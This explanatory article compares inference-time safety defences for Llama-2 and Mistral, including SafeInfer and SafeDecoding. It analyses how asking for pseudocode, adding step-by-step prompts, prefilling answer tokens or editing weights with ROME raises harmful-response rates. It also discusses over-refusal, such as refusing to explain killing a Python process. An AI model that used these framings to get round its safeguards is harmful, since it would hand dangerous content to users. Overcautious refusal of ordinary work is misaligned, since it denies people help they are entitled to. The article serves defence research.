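# Why safety defences that stop direct harmful questions fail under other framings and on edited models

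## Which defences, prompts and models are being compared?

A safety defence for a language model is anything added to an already safety-trained model to reduce its harmful answers. Researchers usually score a defence by asking the model a list of plainly worded harmful questions and counting the harmful answers. That score can be a poor guide to how the model behaves when someone words the request differently or has altered the model. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence of the same name on a small chat model from Meta. With the defence running, the model gave harmful answers to about 6% of one set of questions when the researchers asked them plainly, and to about 17% when they asked for the answers as programs. When they asked for programs after changing a few of the model's internal numbers, the figure was about 24%.

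### How a chat model answers and refuses

A chat model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network affect one another.

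Developers set those numbers in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from an enormous amount of text and other material. In post-training, developers adjust it for use by training it further on chosen examples and giving feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others.

Safety training belongs to the second stage. It is needed because predicting the next token is a different goal from being helpful and harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains this difference and shows how easily further training undoes safety training. Meta trained its Llama-2 chat model on example instructions with suitable replies, then put it through repeated rounds of learning from human feedback on safety data. After a harmful request, a safety-trained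 model tends to give a higher probability to an opening such as "Sorry", while a model trained on harmful answers leans towards "Sure".

This kind of training leaves gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. A company that runs its own model can filter the model's inputs and outputs, for instance. People who download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) can run it without such filters and more easily remove its built-in safeguards.

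The SafeInfer comparison covers three defences from three research teams that act while the model is writing and leave its weights unchanged: SafeInfer, SafeDecoding and self-contrastive decoding (Self-CD). All three change the odds on the next token. SafeInfer also shifts the model's internal state beforehand, and Banerjee and colleagues also tested its two parts separately, as safety amplification (SA) and safety-guided decoding (sGDS). Only Llama-2 has all five entries, because they could not reproduce SafeDecoding on their other model, Mistral 7B, without knowing what data its makers had used for fine-tuning.

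### The same request in three forms

Take a request mild enough to print: how to fake a doctor's note for a day off work.

Papers distinguish simple, instruction-centric and chain-of-thought prompts. Suppose somebody wants a fake note to get the day off. A simple prompt asks directly how to fake one, and the model either declines or replies with some advice in prose. An instruction-centric prompt asks for a short program that takes a name and a date and produces the note. The intent is the same, and the answer is about as useful to that person. A chain-of-thought prompt adds to the instruction-centric prompt a request to work through the program in steps.

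"Program" is a loose term for a model's answer to an instruction prompt. *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses the term pseudocode, meaning an outline laid out like code that need not run on a computer. Some of the paper's sample answers are plain numbered procedures. A harmful answer to an instruction prompt therefore need not be working software, which would make little sense for many of the questions anyway.

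"Chain of thought" also had a different meaning in an earlier paper. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a request for step-by-step thinking to ordinary harmful questions, with no program involved. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 discouraged the harmful act in 78% of its direct answers and in 25% of its step-by-step ones. In the SafeInfer comparison, the steps are added on top of the program. Comparing the step-by-step figures with the instruction figures therefore shows what the steps contribute, while comparing them with the direct-question figures mixes the effect of the steps with that of the program.

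### Edited and unedited models

An unedited model is the safety-trained chat model as its developer released it. An edited model is the same model after someone has directly changed a few of its weights to insert or alter a piece of knowledge.

Models are usually edited to update facts that have gone out of date, because retraining a model with billions of weights for each new fact is impractical, as Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*. They instead used an editing method named ROME to write a correct answer to a harmful question into the model, then asked the edited model other harmful questions. Banerjee and colleagues adopted this approach. In these studies, an "edited" model is therefore one that has been given a piece of harmful knowledge, which is a harsher condition than having a date corrected or a head of state updated.

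Unedited models also differ in how safe they are. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B complied with 91% of 300 plain harmful requests, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with fewer than 1%. Banerjee and colleagues considered the safeguards on their version of Mistral weak enough to use it to write harmful questions, and *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) lists Mistral as a model with weak safety alignment. A defence on Llama-2 reinforces refusals the model already learned in training. Mistral has much less for a defence to reinforce, so I would expect any defence to look worse on it for that reason alone.

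### Six settings, one of them well tested

Three prompt forms and two model states make six settings. For each, the table shows how common the test is and what the SafeInfer comparison covers.

| Prompt form | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The usual test. Llama-2 and Mistral, six question sets | Seldom tried. Llama-2 only, six question sets |
| Instruction prompt | Seldom tried. Llama-2 and Mistral, one question set | Seldom tried. Llama-2 only, one question set |
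| Step-by-step prompt | Seldom tried. Llama-2 and Mistral, one question set | No results for any defence |

Most safety scores come from the top left cell. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that researchers routinely present each harmful request in one standard English phrasing and record whether the model refuses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Choices Become Risks* that open-ended questions may also understate the risk wherever an application forces the answer into a fixed format. For the right-hand column, Banerjee and colleagues believed they were the first to apply a strategy like theirs to both unedited and edited versions of widely used models.

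The group could have filled the empty cell. In their earlier paper, Banerjee and colleagues had already tested step-by-step prompts on edited models, including Mistral, but with no defence running. The three filled cells in the lower rows also offer limited evidence, because they all rest on a single question set, TechHazardQA. The SafeInfer paper states that instruction prompts are possible only with that set. Yet the earlier paper reports results for two other sets, AdvBench and NicheHazardQA, with their questions recast as programming tasks, so the defences could have been tested more broadly.

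### Counting harmful answers

The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

harmful-response rate = (answers that the judge labels harmful ÷ harmful requests put to the model) × 100%

In the published results, undefended Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of the questions in DangerousQA, or about 25 out of 200. On a set of that size, each answer changes the rate by half a percentage point, so a one-point gap between two defences is a difference of two answers. For sets with several topics, Banerjee and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each topic and averaged the topic rates. Undefended Llama-2 scored 43% on direct questions from TechHazardQA, which has seven topics, or about 301 harmful answers out of 700.

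Papers usually call this number the attack success rate (ASR), even when the "attack" is an ordinary question. It is measured only on harmful requests, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score zero, the best possible score. Over-refusal therefore needs a separate measure.

The judge decides which answers are harmful, and with thousands of responses to read, it is usually another language model. SafeInfer used OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered yes or no to whether a response raised ethical concerns. Four people with experience in AI safety then labelled a random 40% of the responses, and GPT-4 agreed with their labels in more than 93% of cases.

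Other researchers use different criteria for harm. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, asked for a score from 1 to 5, and counted only the fives in their harmfulness rate. Zhou and colleagues asked their judge whether the model declined and whether it gave harmful content that a person could use. A bigoted remark with no practical use could count as harmful under the SafeInfer question but not under Zhou and colleagues' second question.

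Rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even if the judges make no mistakes. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that safety-trained models, including Llama-2, originally refused AdvBench's plain prompts nearly every time. In the SafeInfer comparison, undefended Llama-2 has a harmful-response rate of 20% on the same set. The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. Comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are more reliable.

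### The question sets

Six sets of harmful questions supply the numbers.

- AdvBench has 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Many are near-repeats: the makers of *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it.
- DangerousQA has 200 questions, which Shaikh and colleagues generated with an OpenAI model from six adjectives, "racist" and "illegal" among them. Their own name for it was HarmfulQ.
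- HEx-PHI has 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Qi and colleagues compiled it.
- NicheHazardQA has about 500 questions, most of them on six topics such as propaganda, cruelty and conspiracy theories. Hazra and colleagues generated them with a model that lacked safeguards and kept the ones to which a safer model objected.
- TechHazardQA covers seven fields that touch on technology, from biotechnology to banking. The original paper has about 7,745 questions, and the SafeInfer paper describes a version with about 1,850.
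- HarmEval has about 550 questions in 11 categories of prohibited use. Banerjee and colleagues wrote it for the SafeInfer paper, and they also drew the defence's own demonstrations and training examples from it, so a low rate on HarmEval is weaker evidence for SafeInfer than a low rate on the other five.

Only TechHazardQA was built from questions that a model could answer either in prose or as pseudocode. Questions from the other sets can be awkward to convert. For example, a question about the reasons for some prejudice does not turn naturally into a programming task, and a strange answer to such a request is hard to label.

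### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison comes from a short line of work by an overlapping group of researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Hazra and colleagues began in 2024 by studying how edits affect refusals. Banerjee and colleagues added the program form and TechHazardQA, and then the defence, SafeInfer. Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), brought those last two projects together. The people who built the best-scoring defence therefore also wrote three of the six question sets, chose the edits and ran the rival methods. This is common in the field and no sign of bad faith, but it is a reason to want independent replication.

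Llama-2 and Mistral 7B are old models, released in 2023, and the versions in the SafeInfer comparison are small, with about seven billion weights each. Researchers still test on Mistral 7B, partly because anyone can download it and modify its internals, which both editing and these defences require. The percentages describe how these two models behave, and few people choosing a chat model today would pick either one.

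## How do the defences work?

SafeDecoding, Self-CD and safety-guided decoding each compute the next-token probabilities twice, once with the model in a more cautious condition and once in a less cautious one, and use the difference to adjust the final choice of token. Safety amplification acts earlier, on the numbers that pass through the network before it produces any probabilities. SafeInfer applies safety amplification and then safety-guided decoding.

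### SafeDecoding

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak succeeds and "Sure" is by far the most likely first word, words like "Sorry" are still among the leading candidates. A defence can look for those words and raise their probability.

The method uses an "expert", a copy of the model that refuses more readily, to identify which tokens to raise. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories and had the model itself answer them. They used GPT-4 to discard every answer that was not a proper refusal, then trained the copy on the rest. The training method, LoRA, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged, so the expert takes little compute to train and little space to store.

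When a user sends a request, the software runs the original model and the expert on the same text. It keeps only tokens that rank near the top of both lists, going further down the lists until it has a minimum number of shared tokens. Each of those tokens gets a new probability:

P(x) = p(x) + α × (p_expert(x) − p(x))

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 10% and the expert gives it 90%, an α of 0.5 raises the probability to 50%. The software then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

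On a harmless request the two models will probably start their answers in much the same way, so the difference in the brackets is close to zero and little changes. But the same happens when the expert fails to refuse a harmful request.

SafeDecoding corrects only the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest to the ordinary model. Correcting every token would be slow and make the model too cautious, and earlier jailbreak research had found that an agreeable opening is usually enough to produce a harmful answer. However, this makes the defence depend heavily on the opening. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, tested it on Vicuna, an older chat model derived from Llama-2. Against one automated jailbreak attack, SafeDecoding cut the harmful-response rate from 96% to zero. When the attacker supplied the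 first ten tokens of the answer, the rate was 66% with the defence and 67% without it.

### Self-CD

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed self-contrastive decoding to make models refuse less. They had found that chat models react to alarming words whatever the rest of the sentence means. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Adding a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that stressed safety made the problem worse.

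Self-CD uses that side effect as a measuring tool. It runs the model once with the safety prompt, giving next-token scores y, and once without it, giving y′. The difference, Δy = y − y′, is largest for the tokens that the safety prompt made more likely, such as "Sorry". The method then takes some of that difference away again:

final probabilities = softmax(y − α × Δy)

Softmax is the standard function for turning a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. A larger α makes the model refuse less. The method needs no training, and Shi and colleagues report that it reduced refusals by 20% on average with almost no effect on safety.

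This makes Self-CD an odd choice as a rival safety defence. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes SafeDecoding as adding the tendency to refuse for every query, and Self-CD as subtracting it. Yet Self-CD clearly reduced harmful answers in the SafeInfer comparison.

Rearranging the formula suggests why. Since y − α(y − y′) equals (1 − α)y + αy′, any α between 0 and 1 blends the model with a safety prompt and the model without one. The blend is more cautious than the model without the prompt and less cautious than the model with it. If the undefended model in the comparison ran without a safety prompt, Self-CD would look like a defence simply because it adds that prompt. This is a guess, since Banerjee and colleagues do not report the α they used.

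### Safety amplification

A chat model is a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which every layer updates. Small units called attention heads do some of this updating by bringing in information from other tokens. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state partway up the stack can push the model towards a particular kind of behaviour.

The method for finding such a list comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which studied how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The researchers recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with good examples. They then inserted that average as the model processed corrupted prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer. They selected the heads with the largest effect, averaged over many tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs was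 enough to represent the task.

Banerjee and colleagues applied this to refusal. They wrote about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each head j in layer l, average its output over the set of prompts P: attn′(l, j) = (1/|P|) × Σ attn(l, j)(p), summing over every prompt p in P.
2. Add up these averages for the heads in A to get one vector: SV = Σ attn′(l, j).
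3. While the model is answering a user, add that vector to the hidden state at one layer: h′ = h + γ × SV.

They added the vector at layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, because the strongest effects in the function-vector work were in early and middle layers. The multiplier γ sets the vector's strength. They tried values from 0 to 1.2 and settled on 0.5, where both harmful answers and over-refusal were lowest. Above 0.5, over-refusal rose and harmful answers increased slightly.

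Two features limit this design. The heads in A were selected because they matter for following examples in general, not for a role in safety. The vector is also the same for every request, so the rest of the network has to make any adjustment to the particular request. Safety amplification alone made almost no difference on instruction prompts.

### Guided decoding

SafeDecoding uses a copy of the model that refuses more often, while guided decoding steers away from the outputs of a copy that refuses less often. Banerjee and colleagues made that second copy by fine-tuning a model on about 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers, so that it would be more likely to answer "Sure".

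Simply subtracting the harmful model's preferences would cause trouble, because most of them are harmless. It has the same grammar and general knowledge as the safe model, and penalising those would damage every answer. The solution comes from Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, who worked out how to combine models with formulas. They first form a "union" of the two distributions, which gives each token the higher of its two probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

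C = softmax(max(log M′, log M_harm))

M′ is the target model's distribution, after safety amplification if that is in use, and M_harm is the harmful model's. The second step subtracts most of the union from the target:

M_safe = M′ − λC, with λ = 0.99

As printed in the SafeInfer paper, this looks like a subtraction of probabilities. In the method it comes from, the subtraction is done on logarithms. Dekoninck and colleagues multiply the logarithm of each distribution by its weight, add the results, divide by the sum of the weights and apply softmax. The weights here are 1 and −0.99, so the sum is 0.01:

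M_safe = softmax((log M′ − 0.99 × log C) / 0.01)

The division matters a great deal. For a token that the target model likes at least as much as the harmful model does, C is just M′ rescaled, and the formula gives back M′ apart from a constant. For any other token, the formula works out as

M′ × (M′ / M_harm)⁹⁹

again apart from a constant. The exponent is λ/(1 − λ), which is 99 when λ is 0.99.

Suppose that there are only three possible tokens, with the probabilities in the first two rows.

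| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, M′ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Harmful model, M_harm | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Higher of the two | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Union C (previous row ÷ 1.55) | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Weight before final rescaling | 0.50 | 0.30 × (0.30/0.85)⁹⁹ | 0.20 |
| Final probability | 0.71 | almost 0 | 0.29 |

The final probability of "Sure" drops to about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ because it is the only token to which the harmful model assigns a higher probability than the target does. The lost probability is split between the other two tokens, which keep their original ratio of five to two.

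Subtracting the probabilities directly would give 0.18, −0.24 and 0.07. A probability cannot be negative, but setting the negative value to zero and rescaling the others produces the same 71% and 29%. The two versions can disagree when the harmful model's lead on a token is small.

At this strength, guided decoding nearly rules out any token to which the harmful model gives a higher probability than the target does, almost regardless of the size of the gap. For example, if the harmful model gives a token 33% and the target gives it 30%, the correction makes that token about 12,500 times less likely relative to the tokens it leaves alone.

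Dekoninck and colleagues developed the formula to make replies less toxic, and got their toxic distribution by prompting the same model instead of training a second one. They tried strengths of 0.96 and 0.99 on 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. For the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, the average toxicity score was 0.288 with no correction, 0.201 at a strength of 0.96, and 0.186 at 0.99. The stronger setting also made the text less natural by their measure, slightly for Llama-2 and more noticeably for another model, MPT-7b. Banerjee and colleagues used the stronger setting and report that SafeInfer always did best with it.

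### SafeInfer

SafeInfer runs the two parts in order at every token. It adds the safety vector at layer 9, the remaining layers turn the altered hidden state into probabilities M′, and guided decoding then uses those probabilities. The two parts can help each other. If amplification lowers the target's probability for "Sure", the harmful model is more likely to give that token a higher probability than the target does, and the veto is more likely to apply.

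When the target is an edited model, M′ comes from the edited weights. Banerjee and colleagues describe the harmful model as a fine-tuned version of the original model, so it would not contain the edit. A token that the edit made more likely could then have a higher probability in the target than in the harmful model, and guided decoding would not suppress it. Whether this happens often would need to be tested.

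The method also takes more memory and computation, because it needs a second full set of weights and both models have to process the text. Speculative sampling recovers some of the lost time by letting one model draft several tokens before the software checks them against the full formula. Dekoninck and colleagues used it to reduce formulas that needed four model runs per token to 1.44 or fewer, and Banerjee and colleagues also report a clear saving for SafeInfer.

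### What each defence was fitted on

| Defence | Material used to build it | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 36 harmful queries with the model's own refusals | First few tokens |
| Self-CD | None | Every token |
| Safety amplification | About 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers | Hidden state at layer 9 |
| Guided decoding | About 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | Every token |
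| SafeInfer | The material for both of its parts | Layer 9, then every token |

These are tiny amounts of material, and all of SafeInfer's comes from HarmEval, a set of direct questions. This may explain why the defences do worse on instruction prompts. A defence fitted on harmful requests in one form may partly learn the form, and so miss the same request in another.

The formulas show how this could happen. SafeDecoding changes little unless its expert refuses, and an expert trained on a few dozen refusals might refuse a harmful question but start writing when someone asks for the same thing as a program. Guided decoding could even make the program more likely. Suppose that, for an instruction prompt, the target gives "Sorry" a probability of 5%, "def" (which opens a function in Python) 60% and "The" 35%, while the harmful model, trained on answers in prose, gives them 2%, 55% and 43%.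 Guided decoding vetoes "The", because it is the only word the harmful model rates as more likely than the target does, and the probability of "def" rises from 60% to 92%.

Those numbers are invented, and such cases cannot be the norm, because guided decoding alone removed about two thirds of Llama-2's harmful answers to instruction prompts. A more basic problem is that the hypothesis assumes SafeInfer was fitted on direct questions, which is not established. Both sample demonstrations that Banerjee and colleagues print for safety amplification are requests for a function, so at least some of the safe examples were in instruction form, although the questions came from HarmEval. They do not say what form the harmful training questions took.

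Evidence from other defences is mixed. When Shen and colleagues replaced SafeDecoding's expert model with one trained on a different safety dataset, Vicuna's rate of harmful responses under one jailbreak attack rose from zero to 46%. The training data clearly matters, but this experiment changed the whole dataset, not just the wording of the requests.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested AdaSteer in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. Like safety amplification, AdaSteer pushes the hidden state in directions derived from a small set of examples. On Llama 3.1, it cut the number of harmful answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts from 218 to 85, but on 400 direct harmful questions the number rose from 17 to 22. They attribute the increase to AdaSteer's reliance on a fixed set of examples. That may be right, but the increase is only five answers, and RESTA, a defence that adds random noise to the input,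 gave 25 harmful answers to the direct questions.

Self-CD is the strongest evidence that the data used to fit a defence doesn't fully explain these failures. It wasn't fitted on any data, yet it let through about twice as many harmful answers from Llama-2 when the request was for a program. Some of the weakness must therefore come from the model itself or from the limits of safety prompts. A proper test would build the same defence twice, once from harmful requests in direct form and once from the same requests in instruction form, and try both versions on both kinds of prompt.

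### Newer defences

By 2026, much of the work on these methods was about deciding when to intervene. *Please refuse to answer me!* argues that no fixed rule works well, because always adding the refusal tendency causes over-refusal and always subtracting it reduces safety. The paper proposes making the contrast adaptive instead.

In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the fixed contrast but tried to make it sharper. They objected that earlier methods depend on models or instructions chosen by hand. They instead train two opposite "soft prompts", strings of numbers that act like a system prompt but need not correspond to any words. One encourages refusals and the other harmful answers, and the method contrasts the two at each token. In the paper's 2024 version, they report that training takes only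 a few minutes on one graphics processor and is needed once per model. The idea is about as old as SafeInfer, although the conference proceedings date from 2026.

Shen and colleagues developed a more direct successor to SafeDecoding, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD). It trains only the smallest model in a family as the expert and uses it to guide the larger ones. Before answering, the main model rates the request from 0 to 10 on severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. A formula combines the ratings, and the result determines whether α is 0.9 or 0.1 for the whole answer.

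At each token of the answer, the software measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and adds the difference to a running total that gradually fades. When the total passes a threshold, the software applies a SafeDecoding-style correction to that token and resets the total. Unlike SafeDecoding, NGSD can therefore intervene at any point in the answer. When an attacker supplied the first ten tokens, Llama 3.1's harmful-response rate was 3% with NGSD and 52% with SafeDecoding. The model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 82% with no defence to 79% with NGSD and 69% with SafeDecoding.

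With the defence, Llama 3.1's score for answering properly on FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, fell from 22% to 16.5%, although Shen and colleagues conclude that false refusals did not increase. The opening self-assessment may also be a weak point, because it depends on the model recognising the harm in the request as worded. If an unusual framing hides the harm, the defence may select its weak setting. Shen and colleagues say that they tested mainly on controlled benchmarks and that performance in longer, more open-ended use remains uncertain. They add that the method does not carry over easily between model families, because they split text into tokens differently.

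Saglam and Kalogerias change the model's input rather than its next-token probabilities. A model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method generates an answer and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it for 13 kinds of harm. If the highest score is above 0.1, the method tries small random changes to the embeddings, estimates which direction lowers the score, shifts the embeddings that way and generates a new answer. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the user's original words. One or two rounds are usually enough.

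Llama 3.1's 218 harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell to zero, as did those of three other models. This is less impressive because the moderation service used in the method also judged the results. The method keeps changing the input until the answer passes the service's check, so a low final score is close to guaranteed whenever the search succeeds. A different judge might well find harmful answers that the service misses. Still, checking the answer instead of the request has an advantage here, since a harmful program is harmful whatever wording produced it, provided the service can recognise harm in code.

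Saglam and Kalogerias list delay as the most visible drawback. In their tests, the search took about 8 to 29 seconds on average for prompts that needed it. It also requires access to the model's embeddings, which users do not get when a company offers the model only through an online service. The search worked less well on Gemma 3, a one-billion-weight model from Google, where 59 of 278 harmful answers remained. They think the model's safety training may be too limited, or its embeddings too small, for a safe answer to lie nearby. They believe the method strengthens a model's existing safety training but cannot fully replace it.

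## How well does each defence hold in each setting?

On Llama-2, SafeInfer had the lowest harmful-response rate of the five defences in every setting that Banerjee and colleagues tested with TechHazardQA. Its rate was about 6% for direct questions, 15% to 17% for requests for a program, and 24% for requests for a program put to the edited model.

| Harmful-response rate, % | Direct | Instruction | Step-by-step | Direct, edited | Instruction, edited |
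|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.00 | 86.85 | 89.14 | 45.86 | 88.29 |
| SafeDecoding | 9.10 | 27.00 | 19.29 | 8.14 | 24.43 |
| Self-CD | 20.00 | 40.29 | 36.14 | 12.71 | 29.28 |
| Safety amplification | 45.57 | 87.71 | 88.57 | 44.86 | 88.29 |
| Guided decoding | 8.85 | 28.28 | 16.85 | 7.71 | 34.86 |
| SafeInfer | 6.14 | 16.57 | 14.85 | 6.29 | 23.71 |

Each figure rests on 700 questions, so one percentage point is seven answers. Safety amplification did nothing useful by itself, as its results stayed within three points of the undefended model's in every column. The other four defences all let through at least twice as many harmful answers to requests for a program as to direct questions. Editing the model made no defence worse on direct questions, but it made SafeInfer and guided decoding worse on requests for a program.

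### How much could be chance?

A rate of 23.71% means the judge marked 166 of 700 answers as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate such a description from two bolder claims. One is the inference that the rate would also differ on the wider population of such requests, and the other is the evaluation that one system is safer than another. They compare this with a drug trial, where a higher survival rate among the patients in the study is a fact, but calling the drug superior takes further argument.

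The inference can fail simply because a different sample of questions would have given a different rate. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of questions. With 700 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points for SafeInfer's 23.71% and 0.9 points for its 6.14%. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95% interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true difference, extends about two of these standard errors either side of the measured difference. The table applies this method to the most important comparisons.

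| Comparison on Llama-2 | Difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInfer, direct to instruction, unedited | +10.4 | 7.2 to 13.7 |
| SafeInfer, unedited to edited, direct | +0.1 | −2.4 to 2.7 |
| SafeInfer, unedited to edited, instruction | +7.1 | 3.0 to 11.3 |
| Guided decoding, unedited to edited, instruction | +6.6 | 1.7 to 11.4 |
| SafeDecoding, unedited to edited, instruction | −2.6 | −7.1 to 2.0 |
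| Self-CD, unedited to edited, instruction | −11.0 | −16.0 to −6.0 |
| SafeInfer minus SafeDecoding, edited, instruction | −0.7 | −5.2 to 3.8 |

If an interval includes zero, chance could easily explain the difference. SafeInfer's seven-point loss on the edited model is too large for chance to explain easily. Its lead over SafeDecoding in the same setting is negligible, at five answers out of 700.

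These intervals treat the two rates as if they came from different questions, although Banerjee and colleagues presumably used the same sample throughout. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working with the difference on each question instead. Some questions are hard to refuse in any setting, and taking differences removes that shared variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

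paired standard error = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n × (n − 1)))

Here dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference. Banerjee and colleagues report results for each topic but not for each question, and the seven topic differences are enough for a rough check. After the edit, SafeInfer's rate on instruction prompts rose in all seven topics, from three points in cybersecurity to 14 in finance and banking. The average rise is 7.1 points, with a paired standard error of 1.5. Allowing for the small number of topics, the 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 10.7, slightly narrower than the earlier interval. The topic tables leave out SafeDecoding and Self-CD, so the same check is impossible for them.

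Even so, all of these intervals may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the simple standard error for SafeInfer's seven-point loss (2.1 points) were 40% too small, the loss would only just stand out from noise, and if it were 60% too small, it would not. The ten-point loss from asking for a program would still stand out in either case. The calculation also does not measure how much the result would change with a different edit, which would require testing more edited models.

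### Requests for a program, with and without steps

Framing raised SafeInfer's rate by a similar amount in every topic, from eight points (nuclear technology and terrorism) to 14 (biotechnology). On instruction prompts, its rate was highest in biotechnology, at 25%, and lowest in cybersecurity, at 12%, even though cybersecurity is the field where a harmful program would be most natural.

In the instruction column, safety amplification by itself left Llama-2's rate at 88%, but adding it to guided decoding cut the rate from 28% to 17%, and from 35% to 24% on the edited model. On direct questions, adding it cut the rate by less than three percentage points. Testing each part only separately would therefore have led to the wrong decision about whether to keep both.

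Adding a request for steps made harmful prompts no more effective against any of the four working defences, and clearly less effective against two. Banerjee and colleagues introduce step-by-step prompts as a more effective way to get unethical content into an answer, and without a defence the rate of unethical answers did rise slightly, from 87% to 89%. But adding the request lowered the rate by 11 points under guided decoding and by eight under SafeDecoding. The rate also fell by four points under Self-CD and two under SafeInfer, though those drops could be chance.

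### Editing and framing together

Leaving the other settings aside, SafeInfer's results form a two-by-two table:

| SafeInfer's rate, % | Unedited | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6.14 | 6.29 | +0.1 |
| Instruction prompt | 16.57 | 23.71 | +7.1 |
| Change | +10.4 | +17.4 | |

Epidemiologists favour this layout when two risks may act together, because it shows their separate and joint effects, as the reporting guidelines in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommend. With direct questions, editing added only one harmful answer in 700. If its effect had been equally small with instruction prompts, the edited model's rate of harmful answers to those prompts would have been about 17%, not 24%. A test of edited models that used only direct questions would have missed this larger effect.

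Statisticians call such an excess an interaction, but whether there is one can depend on the scale used to compare the rates. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define interaction in three ways for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. Here, p₀₀ is SafeInfer's rate with neither change, p₁₀ with the framing only, p₀₁ with the edit only and p₁₁ with both.

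| Scale | Formula | Value if no interaction | SafeInfer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ | 0 | 7.0 points | 2.1 to 11.9 |
| Ratio | (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) | 1 | 1.40 | 0.88 to 2.21 |
| Odds ratio | The same, with p / (1 − p) in place of each p | 1 | 1.53 | 0.92 to 2.54 |

The interaction is clear on the difference scale. It points the same way on the other two scales, but chance could explain it there because SafeInfer gave so few harmful answers to direct questions (43 before the edit and 44 after). With counts this small, the true increase in the direct-question rate from editing could be as large as 50%. Editing raised the rate on instruction prompts by 43%, so the data cannot rule out that it multiplies harmful answers by the same factor in both forms.

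The difference scale is the right one for anyone worried about the number of harmful answers, because a 43% rise means seven more harmful answers per hundred on instruction prompts but fewer than three more per hundred on direct questions. *Distributional interaction*, a methods paper on genetic and environmental risks, also calls it persuasive to use differences to detect two causes working together. However, the STROBE guidelines point out that no scale reveals the mechanism.

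The other defences give a better clue to the mechanism. Only guided decoding and SafeInfer, which includes it, got worse on instruction prompts after the edit. SafeDecoding improved slightly, though the difference could be due to chance, and Self-CD improved a lot. We would expect this pattern if guided decoding fails to block tokens that the edit favours because its harmful model lacks the edit.

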